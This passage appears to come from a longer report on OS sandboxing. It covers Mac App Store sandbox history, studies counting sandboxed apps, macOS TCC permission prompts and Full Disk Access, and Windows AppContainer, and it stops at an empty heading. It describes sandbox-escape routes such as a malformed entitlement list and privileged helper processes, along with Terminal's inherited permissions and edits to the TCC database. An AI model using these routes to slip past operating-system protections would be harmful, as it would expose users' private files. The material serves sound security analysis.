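On 4 June 2018, Apple announced a redesigned Mac App Store and named BBEdit and Transmit among the programs that would soon join it (Apple, 2018). The announcement described the store's new look and its articles about programs but did not mention the sandbox. Panic, which makes Transmit, wrote that "coming improvements to sandboxing" would let it offer all of Transmit's features in the store. Tsai (2018) collected this statement in *Mac App Store Sandboxing, IAP Trials, Multiplatform Services* but had not seen any details of the improvements.

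One of them was in macOS 10.14 (Mojave), which came out that autumn. Apple's *NSWorkspace.AuthorizationType* lists three operations that a sandboxed program can now ask the user to authorize: replacing a file without changing its permissions, changing certain file attributes, and creating a symbolic link (a small file that points to another). BBEdit uses the new functions to save files that need an administrator's approval and to install its command-line tools.

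Jalkut discovered the entitlement for these operations in November 2018 by reading the list of entitlements inside Transmit. He had wondered whether Apple had made a private concession to well-known developers, but learned that others could request it too. Apple offers it only for programs that are in the store or being prepared for it. In *Installing a command line tool from my sandboxed Mac app*, a developer who also sold a sandboxed program outside the store reported that he could not get the entitlement for that version. Developers who sandbox a program voluntarily therefore have fewer official ways to make it work than those who do so for the store.

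Jalkut also thought at first that Apple now let sandboxed programs send commands to any other program. Other developers corrected him. Sandboxed programs still needed temporary exceptions to do this, so script launchers such as his FastScripts were no better off.

Bare Bones says it returned because both macOS and the store's business terms had changed. The store still had no paid upgrades, but it supported subscriptions, which also bring in money for new versions. BBEdit costs $49.99 a year or $4.99 a month in the store, after a 30-day trial, and the company sells permanent licences on its own site. Because the technical and commercial terms changed at about the same time, it is hard to say how much the sandbox mattered to BBEdit's return, just as it is for its departure.

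### What BBEdit asks for at first launch

Bare Bones put BBEdit in a sandbox with version 12.6, in February 2019, and the program returned to the store on 4 April, according to 9to5Mac's *BBEdit makes promised return to the new Mac App Store* (2019). Bare Bones Software's *BBEdit 12.6 Release Notes* explain why access to the files a user picks is not enough:

- When someone opens a document, BBEdit looks for other files that show whether the document is under version control, how to format it, and where the project defines its functions.
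- To preview a web page with unsaved changes, it writes a temporary copy into the same folder, so that the page's links still work.
- If the user has turned on backups, it writes those beside the original as well.
- Its Open File by Name command searches folders that the user may never have opened in BBEdit.
- Many of its dialogs accept a typed path.

Atlassian had faced similar problems with Sourcetree and left the Mac App Store. Bare Bones instead asked users to give BBEdit the access it would have had without a sandbox.

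BBEdit 12.6 asks for access to the files on the Mac when it first starts. The user clicks an Allow button and confirms the top folder of the startup disk (Bare Bones Software, *BBEdit and App Sandboxing*). macOS treats the confirmation like any other choice in the file picker. BBEdit then saves a security-scoped bookmark so that the access lasts after a restart. The bookmark covers every disk attached to the Mac (Tsai, 2019, *BBEdit 12.6 to Return to the Mac App Store*). BBEdit asks only once, but a user who refuses can grant access later in the settings.

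Tsai pointed out that a program could technically have requested access to the whole disk since 2011, but that few if any did, probably because developers assumed the store's reviewers would reject it. He asked whether Apple had changed its policy or was deciding case by case. One reader insisted that nothing had changed and that reviewers would still reject any program that asked for full access at startup. The reader was probably wrong about BBEdit, because Bare Bones Software announced in its March *BBEdit 12.6.2 Release Notes* that copies from outside the store would stop asking at startup, which implies that the store version would continue to.

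A user can refuse the request and still edit files chosen in the ordinary way, but some features will fail or behave oddly. Bare Bones Software's *macOS Quarantine on Executable Files* explains that when BBEdit changes a script, macOS may quarantine the file, which prevents any program, including Terminal, from running it. Bare Bones recommends clicking Allow as the solution. People who write scripts in BBEdit therefore have a strong reason to agree.

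### How much confinement remains after a yes

An attacker who took over BBEdit after the user had clicked Allow could read and change nearly all the user's files, including SSH keys, not just the open ones, as in Krstić's TextEdit example. The attacker still couldn't reach some locations that macOS protects separately and opens only to programs the user has added to the Full Disk Access list. Bare Bones explains that sandbox access does not put BBEdit on that list. This protection also applies to programs without a sandbox, so it isn't a benefit of BBEdit's sandbox.

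The sandbox still limits which programs BBEdit can send commands to. Some programs, such as those that transfer files to a server, have an "Edit in BBEdit" feature, and BBEdit notifies them when the user saves. Tsai understood that this could now work only with programs Bare Bones had listed in advance. He recalled once adding the feature to a program without needing anyone's permission. He also suspected that a sandboxed program with an exception for sending commands to BBEdit could use BBEdit to reach files that its own sandbox would block, although he had not tested this.

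Tsai called the arrangement "kind of security theater". He thought Apple had given up on making the sandbox suit professional programs and was letting them ask for blanket permission, which also let Apple say that the user had consented. He doubted that users understood what they were agreeing to, and macOS gave them no way to see which programs had lasting access to which folders. But he had run BBEdit without a sandbox for almost 25 years, trusted it, and did not think it had become less safe.

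Bare Bones states that granting access "in no way compromises your security". This is reasonable compared with earlier versions of BBEdit, which had the same access and no sandbox. But it is wrong compared with a BBEdit that can open only what the user picks, because the grant removes most of the file protection the sandbox is meant to provide.

Bare Bones still had to do considerable work. It rewrote the parts of BBEdit that run scripts, transfer files securely and install updates, and moved AppleScripts into a separate process. Users who kept BBEdit's support files at the top level of iCloud Drive had to move them. The Eclectic Light Company wrote in 2026 that a few programs such as BBEdit are both sandboxed and approved for sale outside the store, and called this "quite an accomplishment when it works well". Bare Bones now says its two versions do exactly the same things.

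### Coda and Transmit

Panic could not fit Coda, its editor for building websites, into the sandbox, though another of its programs eventually did fit. The company spent more than a year adapting Coda, and Apple helped with ideas, workarounds and temporary exemptions. In May 2014, with version 2.5 essentially complete, Panic announced in *Coda 2.5 and the Mac App Store* (2014) that the new version would be sold without a sandbox and therefore outside the store. It called Coda "something of a sandboxing worst-case scenario" and stressed that Apple had not rejected it. People who had bought Coda in the store could upgrade for free, and Panic built its own syncing service to replace iCloud.

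Leaving the Mac App Store hurt Panic less than it had feared. Its revenue benefited because it no longer paid Apple's commission and had returned Coda from a sale price of $79 to the usual $99, but Panic thought the decline would have been smaller than expected even without these changes. It added that leaving was easy for an established program with loyal customers, and that an unknown company would have found the decision much harder.

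Panic gave two explanations for keeping Transmit 5 out of the Mac App Store. When the program came out in 2017, Panic said that selling it directly allowed a demo version. In November 2018, when Transmit entered the store, co-founder Cabel Sasser wrote that the company had not been sure Transmit would work well enough in the sandbox, or that Apple cared much about the store (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Transmit 5, the Mac App Store, and Privileged File Operations*). Both explanations may be true, but a count of departures based on the reasons developers gave at the time would not have included Transmit among those caused by the sandbox.

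Panic tells customers that the store version of Transmit still has minor limitations from the sandbox and lacks the Open in Terminal command, which Panic removed at Apple's request. Atlassian had worried about a similar button in Sourcetree six years earlier. The version on Panic's own site has no such limits. Apple's improvements were enough for Transmit, which mainly moves files, but not for Coda, a complicated programming tool. Panic said in June 2018 that it still could not sandbox Coda properly without spoiling how it worked, so Coda did not return to the store with Transmit.

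### Two counts of sandboxed programs

The larger of the two studies is *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019). Between November 2017 and September 2018, researchers at the University of Hamburg downloaded all 8,366 free programs in the German Mac App Store. They compared these with programs listed on MacUpdate, a download site that does not require a sandbox. MacUpdate listed 37,238 programs, but most had dead links, damaged files or versions too old to run, which left 4,672.

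The researchers first checked whether each program had the sandbox entitlement. They then started it, waited about 30 seconds, and used macOS to check whether it was running in a sandbox. They counted a program as sandboxed only if it passed both checks. By that measure, 93.53% of programs in the Mac App Store were sandboxed, compared with 10.94% on MacUpdate. Almost all the unsandboxed programs in the store predated the 2012 sandboxing rule, and Apple had allowed them to stay.

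The second check revealed a security flaw. Six store programs had the entitlement but ran without a sandbox. Each of their entitlement lists began with an invisible marker that some text editors add to files. macOS couldn't read lists that began this way, so it treated the programs as having no entitlements and ran them without a sandbox. A hostile developer could have added the marker to escape the store's main restriction, and Apple's reviewers had missed it in all six programs. Blochberger and colleagues thought the six cases were probably accidents. They reported the bug, and Apple fixed it in macOS 10.13.5.

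*R+R* repeated the study with programs collected between December 2023 and January 2024. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, who wrote it, all worked at MacPaw, a Kyiv company that sells Mac software and so has a commercial interest in how people see programs from outside the store. That interest matters more for the interpretation than for the figures, because the counting was mechanical and used the earlier study's code. They also added a sample they called open source, but the label is imprecise because more than three quarters of the sample came from Homebrew Cask, a catalogue that also includes closed-source programs such as Google Chrome.

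| | Blochberger and colleagues | Pastukhova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store, sandboxed | 93.53% of 8,366 | 99.10% of 4,314 |
| MacUpdate, sandboxed | 10.94% of 4,672 | 26.06% of 564 |
| "Open source", sandboxed | not studied | 17.81% of 1,757 |
| Programs found in both the store and MacUpdate | 173 | 27 |
| – sandboxed in both versions | 53 | 12 |
| – sandboxed only in the store version | 94 | 14 |
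| – sandboxed in neither | 26 | 1 |

Pastukhova and colleagues interpret the rise on MacUpdate as a notable improvement and suggest that Apple's rule has influenced other stores. The samples are too different to support this firmly. The team began with 2,239 MacUpdate programs but got a complete result for only 564, because many would not start or the checks failed. If old, neglected programs failed more often and were also less likely to have a sandbox, the percentage would have risen even if no developer had changed anything. The same problem affects the smaller rise in Apple's store, because the programs from before 2012 that made up nearly all the earlier exceptions are also the most likely to have stopped working on newer Macs.

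### What the percentages leave out

When a program leaves the store because it cannot work in a sandbox, the percentage of sandboxed programs there rises, and it would reach 100% if every such program left. TextExpander and Coda 2.5 are missing from the store's figures for this reason. Programs like TeXShop are missing because their developers never submitted them. Some of these programs may appear in the MacUpdate sample, but it doesn't distinguish developers who tried the sandbox and gave up from those who never considered it.

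Both studies also covered only free programs, apart from some paid ones that Blochberger and colleagues got during a promotion. They cite earlier research that found little difference between free and paid programs. That may not hold for the sandbox, because many of the programs that struggled with it were expensive professional tools. Half of the sandboxed store programs in their sample requested no access to files the user picks. A game or a weather program can adopt the sandbox easily, and it counts as much toward the percentage as a text editor does.

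The figures are also a poor measure of how tightly the sandbox confines each program. The researchers read the permissions a developer had declared, not what users had since granted. BBEdit gets access to the whole disk through a choice in the file picker and a stored bookmark, so a count of entitlements cannot distinguish it from a program that uses the same two features to reopen a single picture. In the store, the share of sandboxed programs with the bookmark entitlement rose from 9% in the first study to 14% in the second, but neither study could show how much those bookmarks covered.

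Temporary exceptions were rare. The most common one, for sending commands to other programs, appeared in 3.2% of programs in the first study and 3.8% in the second. Blochberger and colleagues also manually inspected the programs with the most permissions and found nothing suspicious. They concluded that developers choose permissions sensibly once they have to use the sandbox. This is good evidence that most developers in the store did not respond to the rule by requesting every permission, but weaker evidence that the sandbox suits Mac software in general, since the developers who needed the most access had the most reason to leave the store.

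The percentages for programs outside the store may be too low or too high. Both studies counted only Apple's App Sandbox, so a large program with its own custom sandbox rules counted as unconfined. But some MacUpdate programs counted as sandboxed even though they came with unsandboxed helper processes. Of 110 MacUpdate programs with such helpers, Blochberger and colleagues found that 95 had at least one with more access than the program itself. An attacker who took over the program might escape the sandbox by sending requests to that helper. Only 4 of the 64 store programs with helpers had this weakness.

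### Whether the rule worked or sorted programs

These figures could mean that Apple's rule worked, since almost every program in the store now has a sandbox. They could also mean that the rule left programs that didn't fit the sandbox outside the store.

The best evidence comes from programs available both in the store and on MacUpdate, because two versions of the same product can be compared. In the first study, 147 of these programs had a sandboxed store version, and for 94 of those the MacUpdate version had no sandbox. Blochberger and colleagues acknowledged that some of the MacUpdate copies may have been old. But the pattern suggests that many developers added a sandbox because the store required it and left it out of the versions they distributed elsewhere. The second study found much the same, though with only 27 programs. Blochberger and colleagues concluded that Apple's enforcement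 was the main reason Mac programs had a sandbox, and their figures support this.

The rule therefore led developers to sandbox programs they would otherwise have left unconfined, and people who bought those programs in the store were better protected against bugs in them. The developers' own accounts show that it also separated programs that adopted the sandbox from those that stayed outside it, and sometimes separated two versions of one program, as with Transmit. The percentages don't show how many programs went each way. Finding out would require tracing each program that was in the store at the start of 2012 to see whether it adopted the sandbox, lost features, left or disappeared for unrelated reasons, which neither study did.

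## Permission prompts for every Mac program since 2018

Apple's sandbox rule covered only its own store, so most Mac programs from elsewhere could still do anything the user could. In 2018, with macOS 10.14 (Mojave), Apple began to restrict those programs too, through Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). TCC lets a program do most things but requires the user's consent before the program can access certain private data and devices. Apple was now relying on users to answer the kind of question that Krstić had thought it hopeless to ask them.

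### What TCC guards

An early form of Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC) appeared in OS X Mavericks, according to Rainforest QA, a software-testing company. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that Mojave introduced the current form and that every major release since has expanded it. Mojave also began prompting users for permission before one program could control another with Apple events, a safeguard Atlassian had proposed in 2012.

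Catalina (2019) extended the prompts to ordinary documents. According to Apple, programs have since needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network disks. Many utilities that had never used the camera or contacts now had to ask for consent. By early 2025, the list of protected items in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) also included removable disks, backups, contacts, calendars, photos, the microphone, the screen and the keyboard. The privacy settings grew from seven categories in macOS Sierra to 20 in Ventura, according to the same company's *Should you reset its database or delete it?* (2023).

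TCC doesn't show a prompt when the user picks a file in an Open dialog, double-clicks it or drags it onto a program, because those actions already show that the user wants the program to open it. A tool that searches the whole Documents folder does trigger a prompt, since the user can't practically pick every file. A common complaint is that users can't exempt Documents even if they keep nothing private there, but hostile software could try to use such an exemption to turn off the protection.

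### How macOS checks and stores an answer

The Eclectic Light Company wrote a small test program, Insent, and followed its requests through the system log. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes what happens when Insent tries to list the Documents folder in macOS 26.4:

1. A system process holds the request and asks TCC whether to allow it.
2. TCC works out which application is responsible and checks whether that application has Full Disk Access, a setting that opens all the protected folders at once. If it does, the request succeeds.
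3. Otherwise TCC looks for a stored answer about Documents. A stored yes allows the request, and a stored no blocks it without a prompt.
4. If there is no stored answer, TCC shows a prompt and records the user's choice.

TCC keeps these answers in a database and checks the program's signature before relying on them. Most answers last until the user changes them in System Settings. A user who has switched off a program's access to Documents has to remove the program's entry, and perhaps restart the Mac, to be asked again.

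The folder rules did not stop Insent from writing files into protected folders without consent, according to another article in the series, also called *Privacy* (2026). TCC controlled only whether Insent could list and read their contents. The same site's explainer from five months earlier had said that saving a file would trigger a prompt, so even specialists have had trouble working out the rules.

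### What Full Disk Access gives away

Full Disk Access lets a program into all the protected folders, as well as data such as the user's email, messages and browsing history. Apple intends it for backup and security software, which has to copy or scan everything. Bonnett (2026), in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access*, reports Apple's warnings that a program with this access can read, delete or send out files at any time without telling the user, and that the access also exposes the people the user has corresponded with.

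Full Disk Access also overrides a user's refusal to let a program read a particular folder. In The Eclectic Light Company's test, Insent could not read Documents after the user had switched off its access to that folder. It could read the folder again once it had Full Disk Access, but not after the user withdrew Full Disk Access. Switching off Full Disk Access only returns the program to the rules for each folder.

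Until macOS 27, an attacker with Full Disk Access could also alter the database where TCC stores the user's answers to permission prompts. Apple has since moved the database out of reach, according to a post Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*.

People often grant a program Full Disk Access to get it working. The Eclectic Light Company calls this the simplest remedy for folder problems, but warns that it can leave many programs with access they don't need. Developers have trouble giving better advice because a program can't directly check whether it has Full Disk Access. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, the developer of a backup program wanted to check before starting a backup. Kevin Elliott, an Apple support engineer, replied that no general method existed and suggested trying to read a few important locations. If that failed, the program could tell the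 user that a lack of Full Disk Access might be the cause.

### Why commands inherit Terminal's access

A command typed into Terminal has no window in which to show a prompt, so TCC traces the command back to the application responsible for it, usually Terminal, and applies that application's permissions. If a user lets Terminal read the Documents folder for one command, later commands run from Terminal can read it too.

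Quinn, of Apple's developer support, described a related problem with scripts. macOS can't distinguish a script from its interpreter, the program that runs it, because the interpreter carries out the script's file operations. Giving the interpreter access to the desktop would therefore give every script it runs the same access. Quinn suggested packaging a script as a separate application with its own permissions, which is easy for AppleScript but harder for the shell scripts that most command-line users write.

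*Terminal and Full Disk Access* (Tsai, 2022) quotes the Mac developer Jeff Johnson, who says many experts give Terminal Full Disk Access because the prompts quickly become annoying. Johnson points out that this also opens the disk to every unsandboxed program on the Mac, because such a program can have Terminal open a script, which then runs with Terminal's permissions. Withholding Full Disk Access limits the damage, but other programs can still use whatever access Terminal has.

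Some readers thought Johnson was exaggerating. One objected that Terminal is meant for experts and lacks Full Disk Access by default. Another pointed out that macOS warns people before they open a downloaded script. Tsai replied that a program already running on the Mac could write the script itself, so no warning would appear. He also suspected that less expert users turn on Terminal's access to fix a problem and then forget that it's on. Johnson intended to leave Terminal's access on for his own Mac.

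Any tool started in Terminal, such as a coding agent or package installer, normally gets the same access as everything else run there. The user cannot use TCC to let a backup script read the mail folder while blocking an agent in the same Terminal. To separate them, the user has to start one from a different application or confine it another way. Attackers can also exploit this shared access by persuading people to paste malicious commands into Terminal, and The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving Terminal's Full Disk Access on longer than necessary.

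### Sequoia's recurring prompts

In August 2024, test versions of macOS 15 (Sequoia) began asking users to reapprove programs that could record the screen every week and after every restart, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps* (2024). The change also affected programs other than video recorders, such as Mueller's image editor Acorn, which reads the screen when someone picks a color from another program's window.

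Tsai's *Sequoia Screen Recording Prompts and the Persistent Content Capture Entitlement* (2024) collected dozens of complaints, many comparing the prompts to the ones in Windows Vista that Apple had once mocked in an advertisement. In response to feedback, Apple changed the interval between prompts to a month and dropped the prompt after restarts, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024). The monthly version shipped that September. Version 15.1 then showed fewer prompts for programs that people used regularly, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024).

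Apple wanted developers to switch to a system dialog in which the user chooses what to share each time, much like the file picker. Pixel Envy's *MacOS Should Permit People to Take Risks* praised this because the user knows exactly what a program is recording, and when. But the dialog doesn't work for someone connecting remotely to an unattended Mac, who would need to see the screen in order to choose it. Apple offered a special entitlement for remote-control programs. The dialog also didn't suit Acorn's color picker, because a person choosing a color doesn't want to choose a window first, but there was no obvious equivalent entitlement for it.

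Even with monthly prompts, Matt Birchler, a blogger quoted by Tsai, used enough of these programs to expect 16 prompts a month. Organizations could switch the prompts off on the Macs they managed, but other users needed a workaround. One was to edit the file where macOS recorded the approval dates, which required first giving Terminal Full Disk Access. Someone who wanted to stop prompts about a screenshot tool could therefore give every command run in Terminal access to the protected folders.

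### macOS 27 and the warnings about Full Disk Access

The current release, macOS 27 (Golden Gate), came out on 14 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac. It denies a program access to the containers of other developers' programs unless the user allows it in System Settings, according to release notes quoted by Tsai (2026). Previously, macOS showed a prompt. The new release also protects the data of some unsandboxed programs in a similar way. According to the post about the TCC database, Terminal could no longer read Firefox's profile folder, while the data of MacPass, a password manager, stayed accessible because MacPass was not on Apple's list. Readers objected that people sometimes need to edit Firefox's files by hand.

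In October Apple announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access because of the risk from AI agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). The controls are part of macOS 27.3, which is still in testing in early December. Tsai (2026) tried the version Apple released to developers in November and described it in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The default choice limits a program to particular folders. To grant full access, the user must click a button labelled "Bypass System Protections", click a red OK button for each kind of data, turn the access on, enter a password and confirm again. Permissions granted under earlier versions stay in force, so the new warnings don't affect programs that already have full access.

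Apple is also dividing up the permission to control a Mac. In macOS 27.2, a single setting lets a program send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and operate any other program. According to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), version 27.3 separates assistive technology from automation and lets users, for example, allow an automation tool to control Mail but not Messages. Users can also have macOS ask for permission every time.

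Tsai objected mainly that programs could not tell macOS which folders they needed, so developers had to write instructions and hope that users followed them. Apple has since partly addressed this. Pandey (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, that the macOS 27.3 beta lets a program request particular private folders instead of the whole disk.

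Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, complained that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended, and that Apple had responded with frightening new ones. He couldn't leave an agent to build iPhone programs even on a Mac with no private data (quoted by Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*). Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, was more positive. He thought the folder choices might encourage cautious people to try agents, though he expected experienced users like himself to click through the warnings. He also had some sympathy with the objection that Apple's own Siri AI has similar access without the same steps.

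### What studies of repeated prompts have found

Critics of the Mac's prompts often argue that people stop reading them. Research supports part of this claim, but the studies below tested other kinds of dialog.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, tested whether people who had repeatedly answered the same pop-up dialog would respond when part of its text changed. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the response rate to about a third. More people responded when the design made them take longer to dismiss the dialog. This somewhat supports the slow series of buttons in macOS 27.3, but the experiment measured whether people noticed new text, not whether they made good decisions about access.

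People heed real browser warnings more often than the critics' argument suggests. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Chrome and Firefox data to study more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. For warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, the figures were about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. The design of a warning evidently affects whether people heed it. But a browser warning signals a problem, whereas a Mac permission prompt usually appears when a program is working normally, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to TCC.

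The closest desktop evidence concerns User Account Control, the Windows feature behind the Vista prompts that Apple mocked. It asks for approval before a program makes changes that need administrator rights. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010), in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, observed and interviewed 45 Windows users and found that 69% did not use the feature correctly. All 45 worked in administrator accounts, and 91% did not know the benefits of an account with fewer rights. The study shows that many people misunderstood a desktop prompt, but it did not isolate the effect of repeated prompts, and it concerned control of the system rather than access to private files.

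### Whether the prompts are still worth having

The columnist Adam Engst argued that nobody who had approved a screen recorder once would refuse it a month later because of the new wording. He himself did not understand the phrase about bypassing the "system window picker". TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* called the repeated prompts unnecessary and bad for security. Meta executives have the same worry about AI agents, saying that constant requests for approval can make people agree reflexively, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

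Prompts do sometimes reveal access that people did not expect. Miguel Arroz, one of the people Tsai quoted, learned from them that some games were asking permission to monitor every keystroke. The cause turned out to be careless use of shared code, not spying, but without the prompts he would not have known about it. Even so, he thought weekly prompts were excessive.

Prompts can also change what developers do, whether or not users read them. Jon Gotow's Default Folder X briefly covered an Open or Save dialog with a picture of that dialog, to hide the adjustments it was making underneath. It never stored or sent the picture. Because of weekly warnings about "personal or sensitive information", Gotow decided that the only workable solution was to use a blank window instead, though he found it ugly. Tsai wanted a read-only form of disk access partly to avoid frightening his customers by requesting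 more than his programs needed. Both examples suggest that prompts discourage honest developers from asking for access they can do without, but a hostile developer has less reason to hold back if most users click yes.

Asking users for permission again is most justified when something has changed since they agreed. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, gave the example of Bartender, a menu bar utility that had recently changed owners. Users who trusted the previous owner might well have wanted to reconsider, but Sequoia's prompt did not name a program's developer or mention a change of ownership, so they saw the same question as before.

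## Windows AppContainer, from Windows 8 apps to ordinary desktop programs

Microsoft built its sandbox, AppContainer, for a new kind of program that arrived with Windows 8 in October 2012, whereas Apple asked developers to fit existing Mac programs into a sandbox. Traditional Windows (Win32) programs kept running with the user's full authority, and most developers went on writing them. Microsoft has since separated the sandbox from the rest of the new platform and offered it to Win32 developers as an option. In 2026 it began testing permission prompts for Win32 programs, similar to those on the Mac.

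### How Windows decides whether to allow an access

A Windows program carries a token that identifies the person running it, and a file has an access list that names the users and groups that may read or change it. When the program tries to open the file, the kernel checks the token against the list. If the list lets a user called Anna read a letter, any Win32 program she starts can read it too.

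Windows also ranks programs and files by integrity level, a system introduced in Windows Vista. Most are at the medium level, and a low-integrity program normally cannot change a medium-integrity file. Integrity levels alone made a weak sandbox. According to MalwareTech's *Advanced Desktop Application Sandboxing via AppContainer*, a technical post with a test program, low-integrity programs could still open network connections freely and tamper with one another. Browsers often ran their web-page processes at low integrity, so low-integrity malware could take one over and steal its data.

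AppContainer keeps the low integrity level and adds two kinds of identifier to the token. One is a package identity, which belongs to that program alone. The others are capability identifiers, which stand for declared permissions such as connecting to the internet. Windows then checks the file's access list twice, once for the user and once for the container. The program gets only the access that both checks allow:

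access = user's rights ∩ (package's rights ∪ capabilities' rights ∪ rights given to all sandboxed programs)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears on both sides, and ∪ combines what appears on either. A sandboxed program therefore never gets more access than its user has, and it does not automatically get all of that access.

Suppose Anna has a file called letter.txt in her Documents folder, with an access list that names her, the operating system and the computer's administrators. The same attempt to open it by its path has different results in two text editors:

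1. A Win32 editor runs at medium integrity with Anna's identity. The access list allows Anna to read and change the file, so the editor opens it.
2. A UWP editor, built for the Universal Windows Platform of Windows 10, also carries Anna's identity and passes the first check. But nothing in the access list matches its package, its capabilities or sandboxed programs in general. The second check fails, and Windows returns an error.
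3. Anna then picks letter.txt in the UWP editor's Open dialog. A trusted process outside the container opens the file with her rights and hands it to the editor.

A file's access list matters more than its location in determining whether a confined program can open it. MalwareTech's test program creates a text file on the desktop and adds the container's identifier to the file's access list. The confined process can then open that file but nothing else on the desktop. The *Win32 app isolation* chapter of Microsoft's security documentation explains that most resources have the medium integrity level, so a UWP program can reach only part of the file system and the registry, where Windows and its programs keep settings.

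As on the Mac, the program has a private folder for its temporary files and local data. It cannot see processes outside its container or connect to other programs on the same computer. The kernel enforces all these restrictions, so malicious code cannot avoid them by bypassing the usual Windows functions.

Windows 8 also improved on the first Mac sandbox by letting a program keep a list of picked files to reopen after a restart. Windows 8 had this feature from the start, whereas Apple added its equivalent, security-scoped bookmarks, months after releasing its sandbox. AppContainer was a sound mechanism, and browsers adopted it for the processes that handle web pages, but most other developers encountered it as part of a much larger change.

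### What came with the sandbox

Developers of the new Windows 8 apps had to accept several conditions besides the sandbox. Microsoft later changed most of them.

| Part of the platform | Difficulty for a Win32 developer | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| New programming interfaces | Rewriting much of the program | Win32 programs could enter the store in packages from 2016 |
| Full-screen, touch-first design | Less information on the screen | Programs ran in ordinary windows from 2015 |
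| Microsoft's store | Review, a commission and no easy way to sell directly | Windows allowed other sources by default from November 2015 |
| No support for older Windows | No sales to people on Windows 7 | None: UWP required Windows 10 |
| AppContainer | No free access to files, system services or administrator rights | Packaged Win32 programs could run without it from 2016 |

Windows RT, the version of Windows 8 for tablets with ARM processors, ran outside developers' programs only if they used the new interfaces, and ordinary customers could get those programs only from the store. Microsoft's own Office ran on the tablet's traditional desktop, which other companies could not use. The tablets sold badly, and in July 2013 Microsoft took a charge of about $900 million on its Surface RT. Unlike the first iPhone owners, people who bought a Windows tablet could reasonably expect it to run programs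 they already had.

With Windows 10 in 2015, Microsoft merged its separate platforms for phones and PCs into UWP, which it promoted to companies as well as home users. Microsoft argued that businesses had to test each traditional program for side effects because such programs could affect the whole system, and that UWP would reduce this expense. It gave the example of a traditional program that set the system timer to one millisecond, which kept the processor from saving power. The company using the program found the problem only when testing it on the intended device.

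### Why developers declined

In 2016, nine months after Windows 10 came out, Petri, a site for IT professionals, gave several reasons why UWP still lacked a must-have program. UWP programs did not run on Windows 7, which still had more users than Windows 10. Microsoft had changed its strategy so often, especially on phones, that developers had trouble trusting it. Its own Mail and Calendar programs were also poor examples of what the platform could do.

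Petri also wrote that the sandbox was unsuitable for programs that hooked deep into the operating system, communicated with Windows services or needed administrator rights, which kept many Win32 programs out of it. But Petri did not consider this the biggest problem, because most consumer programs could work within the limits. A similar division had appeared in the Mac App Store, where DoOneThing adopted the sandbox easily but Sourcetree left the store.

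UWP's interface design drew a separate objection. Dean Chalk, a developer of business software, argued in an article summarized by InfoQ (2018) that UWP would not succeed for traditional business programs. He said their users work with a wide screen, mouse and keyboard, and need to see much more information at once than a touch interface allows. A trading or accounting program would have had this problem even if UWP had let it run with all of the user's permissions.

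Early figures suggest that people with desktops and laptops made little use of the new Windows 8 apps. In 2013 Soluto, a maker of PC support software, reported that about 60% of Windows 8 users on desktops and laptops opened one of these apps less than once a day, compared with 44% on tablets. The gap is consistent with the complaint that the apps were designed for touch, although people who bought tablets may have wanted different programs. The figures don't show what people thought of the sandbox, which they would rarely have noticed before opening an app.

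Microsoft did not move its main programs to UWP either. It made touch versions of Word and Excel, which Petri praised, but Office subscriptions gave people no reason to use them instead of the full desktop versions. In 2018 Microsoft set aside new work on the touch versions in favor of Win32 and web versions. Visual Studio, its main tool for programmers, also stayed on Win32. Other developers could see from these choices that Microsoft expected Win32 to last. The choices do not show that AppContainer was the obstacle, since rewriting Office for new interfaces would have been an enormous job anyway.

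### Sweeney's objection and Microsoft's reply

Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games, made the best-known attack on UWP in an opinion article in The Guardian in March 2016. He argued that Microsoft had built a closed platform inside an open one. He wrote that Microsoft was reserving new Windows features for UWP programs and could use them to draw developers into a system it controlled. Windows could install UWP programs from outside the store, a practice called side-loading, but Sweeney complained that Microsoft had turned this off by default and made the setting hard to find.

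He wanted Microsoft to let anyone download a UWP program from the web as easily as a Win32 program, let any company run a store for UWP programs, and let developers deal with their customers directly. Kevin Gallo, a Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows developers, replied that UWP was a fully open ecosystem that any store could support. He added that Windows had allowed side-loading by default since its November 2015 update.

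Gallo's reply corrected Sweeney on the current default but did not answer his worry that Microsoft could close the platform once developers depended on it. Some people wanted it more closed. Petri hoped that Windows would by default install programs only from the store, because this would improve security and the choice of programs.

The dispute was mainly about distribution. None of Sweeney's demands required Microsoft to loosen AppContainer, and removing it would not have met any of them. But developers received the sandbox and the store together, so those who feared Microsoft's control of the store had reason to distrust the sandbox too.

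UWP also caused practical problems for games. People who bought *Rise of the Tomb Raider* from Microsoft's store in early 2016 could not use many of the modifications and screen overlays that worked with the Win32 version. These add-ons change a game's files or put code into its process, which UWP was designed to prevent. The store version also forced the game to sync its frames to the monitor's refresh rate. This was a platform limitation unrelated to sandboxing, and Microsoft fixed it within months.

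### Packages with full trust

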